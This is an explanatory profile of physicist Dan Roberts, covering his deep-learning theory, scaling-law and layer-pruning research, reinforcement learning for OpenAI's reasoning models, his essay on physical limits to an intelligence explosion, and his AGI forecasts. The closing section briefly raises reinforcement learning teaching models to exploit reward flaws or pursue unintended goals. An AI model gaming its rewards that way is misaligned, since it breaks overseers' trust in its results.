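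Engineers already used C = 2, known as Kaiming initialization, so here the theory explained an existing practice. Applying the method to other functions, Roberts and Yaida found that the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in early networks, has no critical setting. For a smooth function, they recommended tanh, a similar curve centered on zero, over the newer Swish and GELU. Designers of large language models have still mostly chosen relatives of Swish and GELU. Those models have other parts that control the size of signals, so their success does not refute the calculation, but it shows that results for plain networks can be poor design advice for other kinds.

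The book contains no plots comparing its formulas with experiments. Roberts and Yaida write that they checked all the formulas on their own computers and that readers can easily do the same.

### Why depth has to be compared with width

Infinitely wide networks of this kind don't learn features, which is a serious flaw. In a real image classifier, early layers learn to detect edges, and later ones respond to fur, whiskers and eventually faces. In the infinite limit, each weight moves so little during training that the hidden layers keep their initial random responses. Training only changes how the network combines those responses into an answer.

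To recover what is missing, Roberts and Yaida use perturbation theory, the physicist's method of starting from a solvable case and adding small corrections. The small quantity here is 1/n:

p(f\*) = p₀ + p₁/n + p₂/n² + …

where p(f\*) is the distribution of trained networks and p₀ is the Gaussian limit. They keep the first correction, p₁/n. The calculation then needs derivatives of f up to the third, and neurons interact in groups of four. Describing the outputs for 100 inputs takes on the order of 100⁴, or 10⁸, numbers, which is still far below 10³⁰. At this level of detail, hidden layers do change during training, and the result depends on the training method, as it does in practice.

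The corrections build up with depth. Each layer receives signals that are already slightly non-Gaussian and adds a further deviation, so the total is proportional to L/n. One measure of this total is the covariance, across random starts, between the squared signals of two neurons in the same layer. Divided by K², it is about 5L/n for a critical ReLU network and about two-thirds of L/n for tanh. With ReLU, 10 layers of 1,000 neurons give about 0.05, so the average over random starts describes a typical network fairly well. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives 5, and the corrections are too large for the expansion to work.

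Roberts and Yaida conclude that a good network has a small but nonzero ratio of depth to width. A network with a ratio near zero cannot learn features, and one with a high ratio behaves so differently from one random start to another that training may fail. They show that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allow deeper networks. In 2023 Roberts, Hannah Day and Yonatan Kahn found another way to limit these variations. They calculated that fluctuations in a tanh network's signals do not grow with depth, to first order in 1/n, where n is the width, if the initial weights form orthogonal matrices, which preserve a signal's length.

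### What produces a scaling law

A neural scaling law describes the regular way a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that the error of language models follows a power law in each of these, as long as the other two are not in short supply. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully looked for the cause of this pattern.

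They started with the data. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, and a standard calculation can break this shared variation into patterns, ranked by how much each explains. For a collection of small photographs and for text from Wikipedia, the share of variation explained by the pattern at rank i fell roughly as 1/i^(1+α), where α is a positive constant. Useful patterns did not give way to noise at any rank, so a model can keep improving by learning more of them.

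Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a linear method can extract at most 3,072 patterns. When the three physicists passed the photographs through a single ReLU layer with random weights, the power law continued beyond that limit. It ended near the number of features the layer computed or the number of training examples, whichever was smaller.

To get a problem they could solve, they made artificial data from M hidden variables whose strengths follow a power law. In place of a neural network they used N fixed random combinations of those variables and fitted them to T examples by linear regression. They averaged over the randomness using diagrams from particle physics, and the resulting formula for the error closely matched their simulations. With the best penalty on large parameters, and with M much larger than N and T, the error follows a very simple rule:

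Error = L₀(1/N + 1/T)^α

Here L₀ is a constant, and α is the same number that describes the data. If α = 1 and N and T are both 1,000, the error is 0.002L₀. Doubling the data alone lowers it to 0.0015L₀. Doubling both data and features lowers it to 0.001L₀, the limit for 1,000 features with unlimited data. Model and data should therefore grow in equal proportion. DeepMind had reached the same conclusion for real language models in its 2022 study of Chinchilla, while OpenAI had earlier favored unequal growth based on its own measurements.

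The power law breaks down when the model or the data set becomes about as large as M. If the model has more than M features and the answers contain no noise, the error drops abruptly to zero once there are M examples, because that many examples determine everything there is to learn. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this breakdown in the language models of the time and suggested using larger ones to estimate M for human language.

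Their model assumes unlimited computing power, so it cannot explain how performance scales with compute. It follows a scaling law even though its features never change, so the three concluded that feature learning, which Roberts and Yaida had worked hard to include in their theory, is probably not essential to scaling laws.

### How many layers a language model needs

If networks need depth to learn features, removing layers should do a lot of damage. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, including Roberts, tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) by removing layers from seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers.

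Language models of this kind are transformers, in which each layer adds its contribution to a running list of numbers, x, and passes the sum on. If the contribution is small, the next layer receives almost the same input whether or not the layer is there. To find the best block of layers to remove, the researchers compared the list entering each possible block, x, with the list leaving it, y:

d = (1/π) arccos(x·y / |x||y|)

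This distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance and joined the layers on either side of it. They then "healed" the model by training it briefly on another 164 or 328 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor.

They tested the shortened models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy stayed nearly level as they removed layers, then fell suddenly to about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Meta's Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20 percent in Alibaba's Qwen models. The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the network, though the last layer was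 essential. Deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well, as long as they healed the model afterward.

On grade-school math problems and a test of common sense, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got worse as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggested that shallow layers hold much of a model's knowledge while deeper ones help with reasoning. They also said that training might fail to make good use of the deeper layers.

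Later work supports the idea that models waste depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping a single layer affected all later ones. Nearly every layer mattered for predicting the next word, but layers in the second half depended very little on one another. Deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse in Qwen 2.5 models across different sizes and types of training, though its measures of depth were somewhat unstable. These findings are compatible with the damage to math scores, since a layer can be necessary without building much on the one before it.

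*Void in Language Models* (2025) summarizes one proposed cause, the way most transformers rescale the input to each layer. This rescaling lets the variance of the running list grow exponentially with depth, until the deep layers do little more than pass their input along. Roberts and Yaida's method of tuning the initial weights addresses the same kind of growth in simpler networks.

Gromov and Roberts also worked on a 2024 study of model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. The study found that collapse can be avoided if this synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

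### The dispute over the theory's reach

Roberts and Yaida wrote that they chose plain networks for teaching purposes and expected many of their results to apply broadly. The results are much less certain to apply to large language models. After a reader summarized the book on the forum LessWrong, Roberts, posting as danroberts, took the analysis as some evidence that using its tools on transformers "might perhaps be tractable".

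Other theorists doubt that the book starts from the right limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes two ways an infinitely wide network can behave, depending on how its final weights shrink as the width n grows. If they shrink as 1/√n, as in the book, the hidden layers hardly change during training, which is called the "lazy" regime. If they shrink as 1/n, the output starts close to zero and the other weights have to move further to fit the data. The network then learns features even at infinite width, which is called the "rich" regime.

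The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the error fell although the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three neurons. Both runs used the same depth and width, so the ratio L/n cannot explain the difference. Roberts and Yaida's claim that infinitely wide networks cannot learn features is correct for their choice of scaling but not in general.

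The rival limit has also been more useful to engineers, because it led to maximal update parameterization, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reusing them on a large one. Roberts had hoped for something similar, arguing in his essay that properly defined settings should work across many widths and depths.

How to scale depth is less settled. In very deep residual networks, theorists can scale each layer's contribution by 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues write that it is not yet clear which matters more. Theorists therefore still do not agree on how depth and width should grow together, the question at the center of Roberts and Yaida's book.

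Some researchers avoid large-width limits. One group studies deep linear networks, which have no activation function and can often be solved exactly. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, much as ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take trained models apart to find out what their components do. Simon and colleagues compare that work to biology and their own to physics, and expect each to benefit from the other.

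Like Roberts, Simon and 13 colleagues (2026) are optimistic that a theory is possible, and they use the ideal gas law as an example of how large systems become simple. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for the field and count scaling laws among its successes. But they acknowledge that no unified framework yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters, as all practical ones are. In his essay, Roberts had called the book only "a first step." When Facebook AI (2021) announced the book, it wrote that engineers adjusted their models largely by trial and error. Five years later, Simon and colleagues say much the same of training methods.

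## Work at OpenAI and views on AI progress and risk

By September 2024, four months after joining OpenAI, Roberts had helped build o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Sequoia Capital called him a core contributor to o1 when introducing its 2024 interview with him, but his exact role is not public.

He later led a team called Foundations of Reinforcement Learning, although The Org lists him as its co-lead. On his website, danintheory, he writes that he now leads Frontiers, a group with no known public description. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, used to head a group called Frontiers Research, which worked on reasoning and on models that handle more than text, according to a podcast from the chip designer Arm. It is unclear whether the two groups are connected. Roberts also sits on the advisory committee of the AIMO Prize, a contest for AI models that solve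 olympiad mathematics.

### How a model learns to reason

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterward, the model tries things and receives a reward for good results, so it can discover problem-solving methods that nobody wrote down for it.

OpenAI reveals little about its own method. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published one, and lecture slides from Stanford (2026) use DeepSeek's R1-Zero model as an example. One round of training works like this:

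1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a competition math question.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
3. A simple program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program ignores the reasoning.
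4. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

5. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in attempts with a positive A become more likely and the words in attempts with a negative A become less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model has no difference to learn from, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

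During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy and the length of its responses rose together. It learned to reason at length without being shown how, because the reward favored whatever led to right answers. But a right answer gets the same reward even when the reasoning is bad. The method also needs a way to check answers, so it suits mathematics and programming best. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, by The Transcript Desk, covers more recent efforts to extend it to real-world work.

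Test-time compute is the computing power a trained model uses to reason before it answers. The simplest way to use more of it is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. According to the Stanford slides, this raised the score of Minerva, an earlier model for mathematics, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on a standard test, but the gains stopped before 100 tries. Taking the most common answer cannot help when that answer is wrong. A single long chain of reasoning can do more, because the model can detect a mistake, go back and try another approach. Three of Roberts's colleagues describe o1 backtracking in this way in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

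OpenAI found that o1 did better on mathematics the longer OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning and the more computing time it used on each question. Labs could therefore improve a model without making it larger. OpenAI still uses reinforcement learning to reward successful reasoning in its 2026 models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

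### Physical limits on an intelligence explosion

Roberts had already written about AI risk while he was at Sequoia. His essay *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* discusses the idea that AI systems able to design better AI systems would set off a cycle of rapid improvement. The essay is undated, but he calls an article from March 2023 recent. He argues that extreme scenarios rest on what is logically possible, when the question should be what is physically possible. People who imagine a machine with unlimited computing power can imagine it doing anything, including creating artificial life or torturing a billion simulated copies of someone, but a real machine takes up space, uses electricity and costs money.

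Money runs out first. Roberts assumed that each new generation of supercomputer for training AI would cost about ten times as much as the last:

| Cost of the computer | Who could pay for it |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Leading AI companies at the time |
| $10 billion | Some very large technology companies |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | The US government, at most |
| $100 trillion | Nobody, since this is the whole world's output for a year |

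He concluded that private companies had two or three generations left and that the whole world, acting together, had about five. Engineering would also get harder. He cited estimates that silicon transistors could shrink by only another factor of four before heat caused errors. A million servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each would need as much power as New York City at its summer peak, not counting cooling. Signals also take longer to cross a larger data center because they can't travel faster than light.

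The final limit is that a large enough pile of servers would become a black hole. The mass of a pile of N servers grows in proportion to N, but its radius grows only as N^(1/3). A mass M becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of 2GM/c², where G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. This radius grows in proportion to N, so it eventually overtakes the radius of the pile. Roberts found that this happens at about 10³⁷ GPUs if each server weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic meters.

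That limit is extremely far away. The pile would weigh about as much as 150 million Suns. Turning the entire Earth into such servers would yield only about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10⁴.

It offers little reassurance, because a machine could be dangerous long before it reached any such size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes an intelligence explosion as a process that ends in AI "vastly exceeding human intelligence", which does not require unlimited computing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines a century of technological progress compressed into a few years, which could bring new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence in a very small space, and nothing suggests that evolution reached the maximum.

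Roberts concedes much of this in the essay. He notes that people do science without GPUs, so a physical bound on scaling may not stop AI from doing it too. He writes that he does not know whether physics rules out artificial life or simulated people, and suggests that someone do the calculation. He also accepts that physical limits probably make no practical difference to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an extremely transformative one, though they matter to people who imagine it as an infinitely powerful god. He writes that physics narrows the range of outcomes but leaves them "not any less crucial", and he recommends weighing the costs and benefits of AI like those of other revolutionary technologies.

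This answers only people whose fears depend on an all-powerful machine, not those who fear one much more capable than humans. The economic limit is more relevant to the second group because it is much closer. But it limits spending rather than ability, and better methods can get more out of the same hardware.

### Scale, ideas and mathematics

Roberts returned to these limits in the Sequoia interview, which was recorded in May 2024, before he worked on o1, and published on October 22. He predicted that scaling would end within five years, by 2029. He said it might end in a "utopia of some kind", in the discovery that AI needs many new ideas, or perhaps in another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline sharply.

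His hosts asked whether ideas were becoming more important than scale. Roberts cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat cleverer ones. Roberts thought ideas and scale worked together. In his view, the transformer was a good idea partly because it suited the hardware of its time, which let engineers scale it up. But he doubted that scale alone would make machines learn as efficiently as people, since children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. He said he was joining OpenAI because he saw high leverage in ideas that go beyond scaling.

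He also expected mathematics to be easier for AI than physics. Programs had mastered games by simulating moves ahead, which works because a game has a clear winner. Searching for a proof is similar, since each step is like a move and the proof either works or doesn't. In physics, choosing what to calculate is often harder than doing the calculation. "What is quantum gravity?" is not a request for a proof, and a physicist has to decide which simplified model captures the problem. Roberts suggested that an AI might need to learn how to make such choices from conversations, emails and scratch work. He expected biology to be harder still, because an independent AI biologist would have to run physical experiments.

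When the hosts asked whether AI needed a government-run Manhattan Project, Roberts returned to the comparison Shaun Maguire had used to recommend OpenAI to him. He said a public project was perhaps unnecessary because OpenAI could play that role. He quickly became uneasy about the remark, said he might not want it quoted out of context, and suggested leaving it as "a nuanced thing". He did not argue that private companies should control powerful AI.

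### The nine-year forecast

A year later, Roberts made a more specific prediction in his talk *9 Years to AGI?* (Sequoia Capital, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He gave the talk in San Francisco on May 2, the date listed in Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025).

According to Roger's Note's Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), Roberts began with a calculation in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, that OpenAI's o3 model had solved in about a minute. Roberts needed about three hours to check the answer, even though the calculation appeared in four textbooks he owned. He then imagined giving Einstein an exam question on general relativity in 1907, before Einstein had developed the theory. In this scenario, Einstein would have needed about eight years of work to answer correctly.

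To get from one minute to eight years, Roberts used a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The length was about one hour at the time and was doubling every seven months. His sum can be written out as follows:

Eight years = 8 × 365 × 24 ≈ 70,000 hours

log₂(70,000) ≈ 16 doublings

16 × 7 months = 112 months, or a little over nine years

This counts every hour of the day, as if Einstein never slept. The trend is based on working time, and at 2,000 working hours a year, Einstein's eight years come to 16,000 hours, or 14 doublings. The doubling time matters more. Seven months is the figure that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published in March 2025, when it also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The table shows what a doubling time of four months would do:

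| Einstein's hours | Doubling time | Years from May 2025 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 7 months | 9.4 | 2034 |
| 16,000 | 7 months | 8.1 | 2033 |
| 70,000 | 4 months | 5.4 | 2030 |
| 16,000 | 4 months | 4.7 | 2030 |

Discovering general relativity may not just be a very long task. METR counted tasks of a given length as within a model's reach if the model succeeded half the time. Those were mostly software tasks with a clear goal, whereas Einstein had to work out what the goal was. Roberts acknowledged the problem, citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that models knew an enormous amount but were not making discoveries of this kind. He suggested that researchers might be asking models the wrong questions or training them on too many competition problems, but his main answer was further scaling.

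He meant scaling reinforcement learning. He said GPT-4o's training had used only pretraining compute, while o1 had added some reinforcement learning and o3 somewhat more. He expected reinforcement learning to dominate eventually. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had once drawn pretraining as a cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, and Roberts showed a giant cherry crushing the cake. His prediction fits his earlier view that scale and ideas work together, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new idea that gave labs something else to scale.

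It also explains what he means by the science of reinforcement learning, his stated subject at OpenAI. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs. Roberts said that reinforcement learning and test-time compute required researchers to rethink what scaling means. His earlier model of scaling laws assumed unlimited computing power, so researchers could not use it to decide how to divide a computing budget between the two.

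### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The prediction about mathematics has held up well. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements that violate this bound, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that the conjecture fails for δ = 0.014, according to the news site TensorFeed. The construction uses algebraic number theory, a field with little apparent connection to the question. Outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*.

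In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems, with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and Roberts had said that clear results like this made games easy for machines. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid motion. According to TechSpot, it used up to 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of combined work, more than twelve times the 70,000 hours Roberts calculated. A large team of agents may therefore reach a difficult result well before a single model can work alone for years. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge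 and adopted the method they were developing. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof, according to the same report.

In the 2024 interview, a host mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and asked Roberts for a similar problem in physics that AI might help solve in their lifetimes. Roberts named the Yang–Mills mass gap. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, two and a half years after he recorded the interview.

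Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use them with great success but have lacked a rigorous proof that they are mathematically consistent in four dimensions. The Millennium Prize requires a proof that such theories exist and have a mass gap, which means that the lightest possible particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the Yang–Mills theory of quarks and gluons, which bears directly on the first of these requirements. The announcement alone does not settle the question Roberts chose, because a proof of existence does not by itself establish a mass gap and the prize problem concerns theories without quarks.

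Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI released that work together with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Roberts had described a similar order of events in 2024, when he said that engineers built steam engines before physicists explained them.

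AI has contributed to physics in other ways. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* described a formula for a gluon interaction that many physicists had expected not to occur. GPT-5.2 proposed the formula, another OpenAI model proved it, and physicists checked it. Roberts did not coauthor the paper. In November, the physicist Nathaniel Craig described working with GPT-6 Astra on a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. According to OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea into a detailed proof.

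These results suggest that the gap between mathematics and physics is smaller than Roberts expected, at least for physics that ends in a formula or a proof. They are weaker evidence about choosing which question to ask, which he thought would be the hardest part. Roberts returned to the subject in a later interview, which danintheory lists as *Why AI Can Now Make Discoveries*.

It is too early to judge his other two forecasts. Scaling could still end by 2029, but his estimate of what private companies could afford already looks low. In his 2025 talk, he said that OpenAI planned to raise $500 billion for computing, although that would pay for many data centers rather than a single training run.

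### Questions he has left open

Roberts says little about AI safety in the essay, the 2024 interview or the 2025 talk. He gives no probability of a catastrophe and does not discuss how to make powerful models follow human intentions. He also does not say whether companies should slow down, or what laws or international agreements he would support. His only reference to regulation is in a footnote to the essay, where he mentions possible "artificial" limits on computing without taking a side.

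He also does not discuss whether reinforcement learning, the method he studies, could teach models to exploit flaws in their rewards or pursue unintended goals. He may have views on these questions that he cannot share. He told the audience at the 2025 talk that OpenAI's communications team had blacked out his slide about the company's plans.
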